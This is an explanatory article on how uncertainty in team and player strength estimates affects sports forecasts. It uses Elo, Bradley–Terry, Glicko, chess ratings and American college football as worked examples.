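# Uncertainty about team and player strength in sports forecasting, compared with point-estimate rankings

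## What do a ranking, a strength estimate and a win probability each tell you?

Sports organisations rank teams and players to decide which clubs go up or down a division, who meets whom in a tournament, and which chess players make a fair pairing. Forecasters use the same lists to estimate the chance that one side will beat another. A list that works well for seeding a tournament may work badly for forecasting, depending largely on what kind of number it contains.

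A ranking puts competitors in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. A rating gives each competitor a number, and sorting the ratings produces the ranking. If three teams have ratings of 1700, 1690 and 1500, they rank first, second and third, but the top two are 10 points apart while the second and third are 190 apart. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) explains that the difference between two ratings expresses how much better one player is than the other.

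Nobody can observe a competitor's strength directly. Results are the only evidence of it, and a rating is an estimate made from them. Most published ratings are point estimates, which give one best value for each competitor without any measure of how far off it might be.

The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every rating in a league leaves the differences between ratings unchanged, so the forecasts stay the same. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that the analyst therefore has to fix the scale by a convention, such as making all strengths sum to zero. Results from two separate groups can also go on a common scale only if at least one competitor belongs to both. An 1800 rating on a chess website and an 1800 rating from a national federation are on different scales.

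### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning a distance between strengths into a probability takes a model. The usual one for contests with a winner and a loser is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives competitor *i* a strength $\lambda_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i}+e^{\lambda_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference in strength into a number between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a win probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a study of chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

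The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite against C, which is a win probability of 86%. The model therefore cannot represent a team that beats a stronger side more often than its general strength would suggest because its style suits the match-up. It also assumes that, given the strengths, results are independent of one another.

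The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit almost identically in practice, so the choice between them matters little here.

### The Elo update

The Bradley–Terry model relates strengths to results but does not by itself provide a running estimate of the strengths. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a simple one for chess, and variants of it now produce the official ratings of the chess federation FIDE and the football federation FIFA. Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, write the standard version as

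$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + K \times (\text{result} - \text{expected score}),$$

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected score for a player rated $R_A$ against one rated $R_B$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

The constant *K* sets how far one game can move a rating. Common choices are 16 for advanced players and 32 for weaker or newly rated ones. The 400 and the base 10 are conventions too.

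A player rated 1700 has an estimated win probability of $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76, against a player rated 1500. If *K* is 16 and the favourite wins, the favourite gains 16 × (1 − 0.76), about 3.8 points, and the opponent loses the same amount, which makes the new ratings 1703.8 and 1496.2. If the favourite loses, the favourite drops 16 × 0.76, about 12.2 points, and the opponent gains them. When the favourite's true chance of winning is 76%, the frequent small gains and less frequent large losses cancel out, so the ratings don't change on average.

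Elo's expected score is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. Multiplying an Elo gap by ln 10/400, or about 0.0058, gives the difference in strengths.

| Elo gap | Difference in strength | Odds on the higher-rated player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Elo's update can be derived mathematically, although many organisations use it as a rule of thumb. If *p* is the favourite's win probability, then as the difference in strengths grows, ln *p* rises at the rate 1 − *p* and ln(1 − *p*) falls at the rate *p*. These rates are the "result minus expected score" in Elo's formula. Each update therefore moves both ratings a small step in the direction that makes the observed result more probable, which statisticians call a gradient step on the likelihood. Szczecinski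 shows that the match is exact only for the logistic curve, as do Holý and Černý. Elo began with the normal curve, for which the rule is an approximation.

The probability of 0.76 is right if the model holds and the gap between the two ratings matches the true gap in strength, but a rating estimated from a finite number of games will generally be somewhat off. Holý and Černý joke about whether a chess player who sees a low rating before a match should decide to play worse. Their point is that players' strengths produce the results, and ratings are estimated from those results.

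Chess counts a draw as half a point, so an expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. It equals the win probability only in games without draws. An expected score of 75% could mean 75% wins and 25% losses, or 50% wins and 50% draws.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A small example shows how a forecaster can track what the results leave uncertain. A team has won eight of ten games against opponents who are all equally strong, so its chance of winning each game is the same unknown number, *p*.

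The prior distribution describes belief about *p* before the results. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of *p*, here $p^8(1-p)^2$. It peaks at 0.8, where it is about seven times as high as at 0.5 and about two and a half times as high as at 0.6. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior distribution.

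This team's posterior is wide. About 79% of it lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and 12% lies below 0.6. That 12% includes a 3% chance that *p* is below 0.5, which would mean the team is weaker than the opponents it has been beating.

Two forecasts of the eleventh game are now possible. The plug-in forecast takes the best single value and computes as if it were the truth, which gives 80%. The posterior predictive probability averages over all the values of *p*, each weighted by its posterior probability:

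$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^8(1-p)^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^8(1-p)^2\,dp} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\%.$$

On the Elo scale, 80% corresponds to a gap of 241 points and 75% to a gap of 191.

The fraction 9/12 comes from Laplace's rule of succession, (wins + 1)/(games + 2), which can be proved without calculus. Suppose eleven points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. One marks the team's win chance, and the other ten are games, eight of which land to the left of the mark and count as wins. The eleven points cut the line into twelve gaps, nine of them to the left of the mark. The next game is equally likely to land in any gap, so its chance of being a win is 9/12. The correction to the raw win rate shrinks as results accumulate. Neyman (2020), in *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession*, works through 70 successes in 100 trials, for which the rule gives 71/102, or 69.6%.

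Real leagues need the same steps for many strengths at once. Whelan and Wodon (2020) carry them out for the sixty teams of top-level American college hockey in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*. Their posterior covers all sixty strengths jointly. Each possible set of strengths implies a win probability through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the posterior predictive probability is the average of these:

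$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{results}) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}}\; f(\lambda \mid \text{results})\,d\lambda,$$

where *f* is the posterior density. The plug-in forecast puts the single most probable set of strengths into the formula. Whelan and Wodon describe that shortcut as "clearly an oversimplification", though the public forecasting tool in their paper used it, because it is so much easier to compute.

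In the ten-game example, the gap between 80% and 75% comes entirely from the prior. A uniform prior on *p* has the same effect as adding two games, one won and one lost. Whelan and Wodon often use a prior that is flat over strengths instead of probabilities, which gives a posterior predictive probability of 8/10. The posterior predictive probability therefore depends on the forecaster's choice of prior, and with ten games these two priors give results five percentage points apart. Separately, plugging an average strength into the logistic curve tends to make forecasts too confident in favourites, because the curve bends.

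### Calibration, sharpness and the log score

You can check win probabilities against results, but not from a single game. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for wins and losses means how far they move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

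Calibration is easy to achieve and doesn't by itself make a forecast useful. Someone who lists the two players in every tennis match in random order and always gives the first a 50% chance of winning will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone predict the winner. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, repeats an older example with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other forecasts 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Both are calibrated, but only the second distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

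However, a forecast should be sharper only when information supports it. If the chance of rain is 70% given the available evidence, a forecaster who rounds it up to 100% makes sharper forecasts but loses calibration, because it stays dry on about three in ten such days.

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian league football with the betting market's final prices. The model's home-win probabilities needed essentially no recalibration, while the market's were slightly too cautious. The market still forecast better overall because its probabilities were sharper.

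The log score combines both qualities in one number. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. Forecasters usually average it over many games and often call it log loss, as *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match* (2026) does. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Always saying 50% scores 0.693, a useful benchmark. A forecast of 80% scores 0.223 if the team wins and 1.609 if it loses, and a forecast of 75% scores 0.288 or 1.386.

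Reasonable forecasts get similar average log scores. If the ten-game team's real chance of winning is 75%, the plug-in forecast of 80% will average 0.570 and the forecast of 75% will average 0.562. But if the team had won all ten games, the plug-in forecast would be 100%, while the uniform prior would give 11/12, and a single loss would make the plug-in forecast's log score infinite.

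## What does a ranking of point strengths leave out?

A list of point strengths leaves out how certain the order is, how much evidence lies behind each number, and which errors several teams share. It also doesn't show that, for some teams, the results don't determine a finite strength, so the listed number comes partly from the method of calculation. These omissions matter to forecasters because a forecast uses the gap between two strengths, and each omission can make that gap misleading.

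### How sure is the order?

A player rated 2776 ranks above one rated 2771, but a little luck could easily have reversed their order. Szczecinski gives a rule of thumb for how large a gap has to be to be meaningful. It starts from the typical error in an Elo rating, which follows from the update formula.

Suppose a player's rating is too high by a small amount *e*. The player then scores less than the formula expects, by about $e\,p(1-p)/s$ per game, where *p* is the win probability and *s* is 400/ln 10, or about 174. On average, each game pulls the rating back towards the truth by *K* times that shortfall. Each result also contains luck, which adds $K^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of the rating. After many games the two effects balance. If *v* is the variance of the error, the pull removes about $2Kp(1-p)v/s$ per game, and so

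$$\frac{2K\,p(1-p)}{s}\,v = K^2p(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v = \frac{Ks}{2}.$$

The win probability cancels, so the error is about the same size whoever the opponents are. Szczecinski checked the formula by simulating 30 players. With an average *K* of 20, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740, and the simulations gave 1,762. With a *K* of 60, its prediction was about 10% too low.

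If the errors in two ratings are independent, their variances add, and the error in the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Ks}$. For an observed gap *g*, the probability that the higher-rated player really is stronger is then

$$P(\text{higher-rated player is stronger}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{Ks}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A gap of $\sqrt{Ks}$ gives 84% confidence, and half that gap gives 69%. With a *K* of 20 the 84% threshold is √(20 × 174), or 59 points. Szczecinski's paper prints 90, which is a slip.

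Szczecinski compares the rule with the top of FIDE's March 2026 list and takes FIDE's smallest *K* to be 16, but FIDE (2023) sets *K* at 10 for anyone whose published rating has ever reached 2400. That includes all the top players, so their threshold is √(10 × 174), or about 42 points.

Szczecinski reports that neighbours in the top 20 are all less than 20 points apart. But in the list published in *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), a chess.com article, Magnus Carlsen, on 2840, leads Hikaru Nakamura by 30 points. The other 18 gaps range from 0 to 19 points, and four pairs have identical ratings.

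| Pair (rank) | Gap | Chance that the higher-rated player is stronger | The same, if half the games are draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen (1) and Nakamura (2) | 30 | 76% | 85% |
| Nakamura (2) and Caruana (3) | 15 | 64% | 69% |
| Caruana (3) and Keymer (4) | 19 | 68% | 74% |
| Keymer (4) and Abdusattorov (5) | 5 | 55% | 57% |
| Keymer (4) and Niemann (17) | 41 | 84% | 92% |

The last column accounts for draws, which are common among top chess players, because the rule assumes that every game has a winner. Draws make results less noisy. If two equal players draw half their games, the variance of a result is 0.125 instead of 0.25, the same derivation halves *v*, and the threshold falls to about 30 points. Carlsen's lead is just above that threshold. Most neighbours in the ranking remain close to a coin toss either way.

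Szczecinski points out that the independence assumption is a simplification, because the same games produce both ratings. When two players meet, a lucky win raises one rating and lowers the other, so the gap between them is less reliable than the rule implies. The rule also treats every true gap as equally plausible beforehand, and it applies only to players whose records are long enough for their ratings to have settled.

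Changes in the list are consistent with errors of this size. For example, Arjun Erigaisi lost 30 points in February 2026 and dropped from 5th to 12th. Some of that loss may have been a real change in form, but the rating alone doesn't show how much was luck.

### Ranges of ranks

To put a range on a player's rank, statisticians usually start with an interval for every competitor's strength. The player's best possible rank is one more than the number of intervals wholly above the player's own. The worst possible rank is the total number of competitors minus the number of intervals wholly below it.

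Ranges of ranks depend on all the players' intervals being right at once, so each interval has to be wider than usual. For 20 players and 95% overall confidence, a standard correction widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard deviations on either side. With the errors derived above for top chess players, that is about 89 points on either side, so two players' intervals overlap unless their ratings differ by more than 178 points. The whole top 20 spans 111 points, so every player's range of ranks within that group is 1 to 20.

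Ranges are tighter when they are based on the differences between players, as in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022). A top 20 has 190 pairs, and the same correction requires a gap of about 152 points to separate two players. Allowing for draws as in the table lowers this to about 108 points, which places Carlsen above the last three players but separates no other pair. Ranges that hold for all players at once also give a set of candidates for first place, as *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) explains. Here that set contains 17 of the 20 players.

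These ranges are cautious, and newer methods try to narrow them. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, generate artificial noise, subtract it from the observed results, estimate the strengths again and record the ranking that comes out. Repeating this many times gives a collection of rankings that the real results could plausibly have come from. They applied it to goal differences in the 2023–24 English Premier League:

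| Team | Goal difference | 95% range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester City | +62 | 1–2 |
| Arsenal | +62 | 1–2 |
| Liverpool | +45 | 3 |
| Newcastle | +23 | 4 |
| Aston Villa | +15 | 5–7 |
| Everton | −11 | 12–16 |
| Sheffield United | −69 | 20 |

Some of these ranges look too narrow. If the goal difference in a single match typically varies by about 1.7 goals around what the two teams' strengths imply, luck alone moves the difference between two teams' totals by about 15 goals over a 38-game season. Liverpool finished 17 goals behind Arsenal, so there is roughly a 13% chance that Liverpool was the stronger team, yet the method's range for Liverpool includes only third place.

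One likely cause is a filter in the method, which discards simulated rankings that reverse too many pairs from the observed order. Chandra and Xie report a tolerance of 2% for the Premier League but used 10% in a test on simulated football results. In that test, the ranges contained the true rank 95% to 97% of the time, but this doesn't show that the method works as well with a 2% tolerance.

### Unequal evidence

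A list of point estimates doesn't show how much evidence is behind each one. Suppose one team has won 8 of 10 games and another has won 78 of 100, all against equally strong opponents. Sorting by win rate puts the first team ahead, 80% to 78%. With the uniform prior from the ten-game example, their estimated win probabilities are 75% and 77.5%, which reverses the order. The ten-game team still has about a 46% chance of being the stronger one.

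The reversal happens because the prior adjusts the estimate from the shorter record more. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that this kind of adjustment would not change the order if all the estimates were equally precise. So unequal evidence affects who should rank higher as well as how confident we should be.

Chess ratings vary widely in how many games they are based on. FIDE publishes a newcomer's first rating after as few as five games, in the same column as the ratings of players with decades of results. A newcomer's *K* is 40 for the first 30 games so the rating can move quickly, but Szczecinski estimates that an Elo rating needs between 8*s*/*K* and 12*s*/*K* games to settle, or 35 to 52 games at that *K*. FIDE also publishes each player's *K* and the number of games in the latest rating period, which gives readers some idea of which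 ratings to trust.

Season length causes a similar problem when people compare sports. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) reports that the best team in a season wins about 87% of its games in the NFL but only 61% in Major League Baseball. NFL teams then played 16 regular-season games and baseball teams played 162. An average team's win rate has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points over 16 games but only 3.9 over 162, so luck accounts for part of the NFL figure.

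Schedules matter too, because a win over a strong team is better evidence of strength than a win over a weak one. Gu and Koenker simulated 100 players under two kinds of schedule. When the pairings were random, ranking players by a simple score based on their wins worked well. When players mostly met others of similar ability, it did badly, because good players then lost about as often as weak ones. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem because it accounts for the strength of each opponent.

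### Unbeaten and winless teams

The Bradley–Terry model has its own trouble with teams that win everything. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting it, picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the condition that these strengths satisfy. Each competitor's expected number of wins has to equal its actual number:

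$$w_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j),$$

where $w_i$ is the number of games *i* won and $m_{ij}$ is the number of games *i* played against *j*. A team that won all 16 of its games needs 16 expected wins from 16 games. But the model gives a win probability below 1 for every finite strength, so no finite strength works.

The 2007 New England Patriots won all 16 of their NFL regular-season games. If their opponents were all equally strong, a 16–0 season would be 13% likely for a Patriots team 2 units stronger than them, 75% likely at 4 units, and 96% likely at 6. The likelihood keeps rising as the advantage grows, so the best estimate of the Patriots' strength is infinite. The 2008 Detroit Lions lost all 16 games, so their estimate is minus infinity.

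An infinite strength gives a 100% plug-in forecast, just as ten wins from ten games did, and two unbeaten teams with infinite strengths can't be compared. FIDE has the same problem in its table for converting scores into rating differences, where it describes the difference for a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and lists it as 800 points by convention.

Analysts get a finite strength for an unbeaten team by adding something to the data. One method described by Hamilton and Tawn gives each team an imaginary opponent of average strength and credits the team with a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss against it. Early ratings of American college hockey teams used half a win and half a loss. That gives a team that went 16–0 against average opponents a strength of ln(16.5/0.5), or 3.5, which is about 607 Elo points above average. A quarter of a win and a quarter of a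 loss would give 4.2, or about 725 points. The 118-point difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice, and a list that prints only one of these numbers doesn't show it.

FIDE does something similar for newcomers, adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 before calculating a first rating. A newcomer who wins five games against players rated 1800 therefore has 6 points from 7 games and gets a rating of 2109. Without the imaginary draws, the rating would be 2600.

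A running Elo rating can't become infinite, because each game moves it by at most *K* points. But the rating of a player who never loses keeps climbing, more and more slowly, and its value depends largely on how many games the player has played.

The estimated gap between two leagues can also be infinite. Suppose teams from two leagues play only one game against each other. Raising the strength of every team in the winner's league by the same amount leaves the within-league probabilities unchanged and makes the result of that game more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore puts every team in the winner's league infinitely far above every team in the other.

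### Shared errors

American college football is close to this situation. It has many teams, and each plays few games, mostly within its own league. Results show fairly well who is strongest in a league, but not how the leagues compare, so a ranking that overrates one league overrates all its teams.

Shared errors change what a gap between two ratings means. The variance of the difference between two strengths is

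$$\text{Var}(\lambda_A-\lambda_B) = \text{Var}(\lambda_A)+\text{Var}(\lambda_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(\lambda_A,\lambda_B).$$

The uncertainty in the gap between two strengths depends partly on the covariance, which measures how far the errors in the two estimates move together. If each strength has a standard deviation of 100 Elo points and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 141 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might for two teams from one league, it is only 63. Printing a margin of error beside each rating doesn't show this difference, because the margins would be the same in both cases.

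Tarlow, Graepel and Minka (2014), in *Knowing what we don't know in NCAA Football ratings*, estimated these covariances for the 14 college seasons from 2000–01 to 2013–14. Their model adds a league strength to each team's own strength and accounts for home advantage and random variation in each game. They used expectation propagation to approximate the joint posterior distribution over all the strengths. In the 2011–12 season, the covariances were high within leagues and moderate between some pairs of leagues. Between many other pairs they were close to zero, so the relative strength of those leagues was very uncertain.

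To show the uncertainty in the order, Tarlow and colleagues drew thousands of sets of team strengths from the posterior and sorted each one into a ranking. A team's probability of being the strongest is the share of these rankings in which it comes first. The researchers plotted the rankings side by side, so more likely orders take up more width.

The plot for 2013–14 shows Florida State as the team most likely to be the strongest, although it was third in average strength behind Auburn and Alabama. This is likely because Auburn and Alabama play in the same league, so each was the strongest team in only some of the cases in which that league was strong.

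Tarlow and colleagues used the posterior to choose who should play for the championship. They define the "expected controversy" of a final as the probability that its winner is not the strongest team in the country. The strongest team can only become champion if it plays in the final and wins it, so for a final between A and B

$$\text{expected controversy} = 1 - P(A \text{ is strongest and wins}) - P(B \text{ is strongest and wins}).$$

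In 2013–14, Auburn and Alabama were the top two teams by average strength, but the winner of a final between them would have had only a 19.2% chance of being the strongest team. The winner of a final between Auburn and Florida State would have had a 32.9% chance.

The covariance explains much of the difference. A game between Auburn and Alabama would help show which is stronger but would provide little information about Florida State. A game between Florida State and Auburn would provide information about all three teams. If Florida State won, the estimate for Auburn would fall, and the estimate for Alabama would fall with it. If Auburn won, Florida State would no longer look like the strongest team.

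The Bowl Championship Series, the official system at the time, also chose Auburn and Florida State. It picked the pairing with the lowest expected controversy in 8 of the 14 seasons. The biggest disagreements involved teams with strong records from less prominent leagues. In 2009–10, for example, the expected controversy was 56.6% for Alabama against Cincinnati, 59.1% for the official final of Alabama against Texas, and 66.1% for Alabama against Florida, the model's top two teams.

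When Tarlow and colleagues chose four-team tournaments in the same way, they picked the top four teams by average strength in only 2 of the 14 seasons. They usually included at least one team whose strength was less certain. Four-team tournaments lowered expected controversy by about 5 to 10 percentage points compared with a single final.

These percentages all come from the model's own posterior. Tarlow and colleagues did not forecast held-out games, check calibration or compare their forecasts with those from point estimates. If the model exaggerates the uncertainty between leagues, the scores will be wrong, and the recommended finals may be too. The model also ignores changes in strength during the season. The study gives a good reason to track shared errors, but it doesn't show that doing so improves forecasts.

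### Do official rankings need to change?

Sports organisations have good reasons to publish a plain list. Relegation and seeding need a definite order, which a range such as "between 12th and 16th" doesn't provide. Competitors also need to be able to check the result. Szczecinski notes that statisticians have proposed many alternatives to Elo but none has displaced it, which he attributes to its simplicity and transparency.

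Published rules also make errors easier to correct. In March 2026, FIDE (2026) found that its new list included a match that broke its registration rules. It removed the match and took Sergey Karjakin, who had re-entered as world number ten, off the list.

But an organisation can keep its official order and publish the uncertainty beside it. Zhang (2026), in *Ranking with Confidence*, does this for simple methods such as averaging each competitor's finishing positions. Anyone can still check the order, and each competitor also gets a range of ranks. Zhang's calculation assumes that competitors' performances are independent, which may be reasonable for a series of races but doesn't fit head-to-head games, where one side's win is the other's loss.

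A league title is awarded for results, so the club with the most points deserves it whether or not it is the strongest. But forecasters have no reason to limit themselves to the official numbers.

The hardest cases arise when officials choose which teams play, as in college football. Minimising expected controversy can mean choosing a team whose strength is less certain over one with a higher rating. The excluded team would have to accept a decision it couldn't check without running the model.

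## Why do point strengths tend to overrate favourites?

When a forecaster treats ratings as exact, favourites usually win less often than the Elo formula predicts, for two reasons. The first is the effect of averaging over the possible true gaps in strength. The win curve flattens as the gap between two players grows, so the favourite's chance of winning falls more if the true gap is smaller than the rating gap than it rises if the true gap is larger by the same amount. The second is regression to the mean. If most competitors are about equally strong, a large rating gap is partly luck, and the true gap is usually smaller.

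Suppose that in an artificial league the gap between two ratings is always wrong by exactly 200 points, and is equally likely to be too large or too small. When two ratings differ by 200 points, the true gap is either 0 or 400, so the favourite's real chance of winning is either 50% or 91%.

If true gaps of 0 and 400 points are equally common in the league, these favourites, rated 200 points ahead, win 70.5% of their games, while Elo gives them 76%. Their average true gap is still 200 points, so the whole shortfall comes from averaging the win probabilities for the two gaps. Now suppose true gaps of 0 are four times as common as true gaps of 400. The average true gap behind a 200-point rating gap is then only 80 points, so regression to the mean lowers the Elo forecast from 76% to 61.3%. Averaging the win probabilities takes off another three points, because the favourites win 0.8 × 50% +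 0.2 × 91%, or 58.2%, of their games.

### Averaging over the uncertainty

For the logistic curve, the averaging effect has an exact formula. Let *f* be the curve, *x* the rating gap and *d* the possible error in it, both in units of strength (about 174 Elo points each). If the true gap is equally likely to be *x* + *d* or *x* − *d*, the favourite's chance of winning is

$$\frac{f(x+d)+f(x-d)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\sinh x}{2(\cosh x+\cosh d)},$$

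where $\sinh x=(e^x-e^{-x})/2$ and $\cosh x=(e^x+e^{-x})/2$. With no error, cosh *d* is 1 and the right-hand side equals *f*(*x*). As *d* grows, so does cosh *d*, and the favourite's chance falls towards 50%. This holds even when *d* is so large that the favourite may really be the weaker player. Any symmetric spread of errors is a mixture of such pairs, so the result covers the bell curve too.

*Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018), a blog post by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, argues that any win curve that is steepest at a gap of zero and flattens out towards 100% will overestimate the stronger player once the ratings are uncertain. Smoothing the curve already averages over the errors in the ratings, so Regan is wrong to add that a smoothed curve must also be too high because it has the same shape. Averaging again counts the same uncertainty twice. However, a smoothed curve applies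 one correction to everybody, so it is too cautious for players with long records and too confident for newcomers.

The argument also depends on the true gap being spread evenly around the rating gap, which is different from ratings being spread evenly around the truth. In the artificial league, players with a true gap of 400 points have ratings that differ by 200 or 600 points, so Elo gives the stronger player a 76.0% or 96.9% chance of winning. These forecasts average 86.5%, but the stronger player actually wins 90.9% of the time. So although plug-in forecasts underrate players who really are much stronger, they overrate players who are favourites according to the ratings. The overrating matters in practice because a forecaster sees only the ratings.

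Put another way, the plug-in forecast is a median, but the forecaster needs a mean. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) make this point in *Progression to the mean* about medical risk predictions, which use the same logistic curve. If belief about the gap follows a normal distribution, plugging in its centre gives the median of the possible win probabilities. For a gap of 200 points with a standard deviation of 141, the plug-in forecast is 76.0%, while a gap one standard deviation larger gives 87.7% and one standard deviation smaller gives 58.4%. Half the possibilities fall on each side of 76.0%, but those below it lie further away, so the mean is lower.

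Sadatsafavi and Riley also explain why decisions should use the mean. The expected benefit of treating a patient rises linearly with the patient's risk, so a doctor who is unsure of the risk should act on its mean. The same holds for a bet at fixed odds, because its expected profit rises linearly with the win probability.

### Glicko's correction factor

The statistician Mark Glickman designed the Glicko rating system, which keeps a rating deviation (RD) for each player alongside the rating. Its forecast shrinks the rating gap by a factor *g* before putting it into the Elo formula:

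$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-g(R_A-R_B)/400}},\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2\,\mathrm{RD}^2/\pi^2}}.$$

Here *q* is ln 10/400, or about 0.00576, and RD² is the sum of the two players' squared deviations.

The factor comes from treating a game as the true gap plus random luck, with the favourite winning when the total is above zero. If the luck follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/(3*q*²), a standard deviation of about 315 points, the result is the Elo curve. Uncertainty about the gap adds RD² to that variance. Glicko treats the total as still logistic, which stretches the scale by √(1 + 3*q*²RD²/π²) and has the same effect as dividing the gap by that amount.

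This also shows why rating errors have to be fairly large before averaging matters. They compete with 315 points of luck in every game. For a favourite by 200 points:

| RD of each player | *g* | Effective gap | Glicko forecast | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 50 | 0.976 | 195 | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 100 | 0.912 | 182 | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| 200 | 0.744 | 149 | 70.2% | 68.7% |

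The last column averages the Elo curve numerically over a normal distribution for the gap. Glicko's formula corrects slightly too little. A logistic distribution has a sharper peak than a normal distribution with the same variance, so matching the variances slightly overstates luck in nearly even games. Szczecinski instead matches the slopes of the two curves at a gap of zero, which gives closer values of 73.6% and 69.1% in the last two rows.

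Because *g* multiplies the rating gap, it takes more Elo points off a bigger favourite. The drop in win probability, though, is largest for moderate favourites. With an RD of 100 for each player, it is about two percentage points for a favourite by 300 Elo points and only one for a favourite by 600, who is close to certain to win either way.

### Regression to the mean

Averaging over the uncertainty in the gap between two players' strengths still centres the estimate on the gap in their ratings, which is often wrong. In the extreme case of a league where everyone is equally strong, luck alone would still spread the ratings. With a *K* of 60, about one pair in twenty would differ by 200 points or more. Elo would give the higher-rated player in such a pair at least a 76% chance of winning, when the real chance is 50%.

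How far to shrink a gap depends on how much of the variation in ratings is real. Suppose true strengths in a league follow a normal distribution with variance $v_\theta$, and each rating has an independent normal error with variance *v*. For two competitors picked at random, the true gap has variance $2v_\theta$ and the rating gap *z* has variance $2v_\theta+2v$. The expected true gap is the rating gap times the real share of that variance:

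$$E(\text{true gap}\mid z)=\frac{2v_\theta}{2v_\theta+2v}\,z=\frac{z}{a},\qquad a=1+\frac{v}{v_\theta}.$$

The true gap remains uncertain after this adjustment, with variance 2*v*/*a*. Averaging the win curve over that remaining uncertainty stretches the scale again. Szczecinski combines the two steps into one factor,

$$\beta=a\sqrt{1+\frac{2v}{a\,(1.6\,s)^2}},$$

where *s* is the 174-point scale and 1.6 comes from matching the normal curve to the logistic one. The forecaster divides the rating gap by β and then uses the Elo formula as usual. The *a* in front is regression to the mean, and the square root is averaging.

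Szczecinski tested the factor on simulated games among 30 players whose true strengths came from a distribution with a variance of 0.5 in units of strength, or a standard deviation of 123 Elo points. The error variance is *v* = *Ks*/2, the formula from the previous section. For a *K* of 60, *v* is 5,220 and $v_\theta$ is 15,138, so *a* is 1 + 5,220/15,138, or 1.345. The square root is only 1.049.

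| | *K* = 20 | *K* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a rating's error | 42 points | 72 points |
| Regression to the mean | 1.115 | 1.345 |
| Averaging | 1.020 | 1.049 |
| Combined factor β | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Factor that best fitted the simulated results | 1.13 | 1.45 |

(Szczecinski lists the formula's results as 1.10 and 1.40, slightly below what it gives with these settings.) With a *K* of 60, the forecast for a 200-point favourite falls from 76.0% to 70.2% after regression to the mean, and to 69.3% after averaging as well. Correcting only for averaging, with the gap left at 200 points, would give 74.7%, close to the plug-in forecast of 76.0%.

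The home advantage in the simulation is a check that these are separate effects. It was worth about 61 points, and the formula treats it as known. A known advantage has no luck in it, so it shouldn't regress, and only averaging should reduce it. The formula therefore divides the rating gap by 1.41 but the home advantage by only 1.05, which takes the home advantage from 0.35 to 0.33 in units of strength. The value that best fitted the simulated results was also 0.33.

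When the errors are small, regression to the mean adds about $v/v_\theta$ to the factor, and averaging adds about *v*/278², where 278 is 1.6 × 174. Regression to the mean is therefore the larger effect when the standard deviation of true strengths is below about 278 Elo points.

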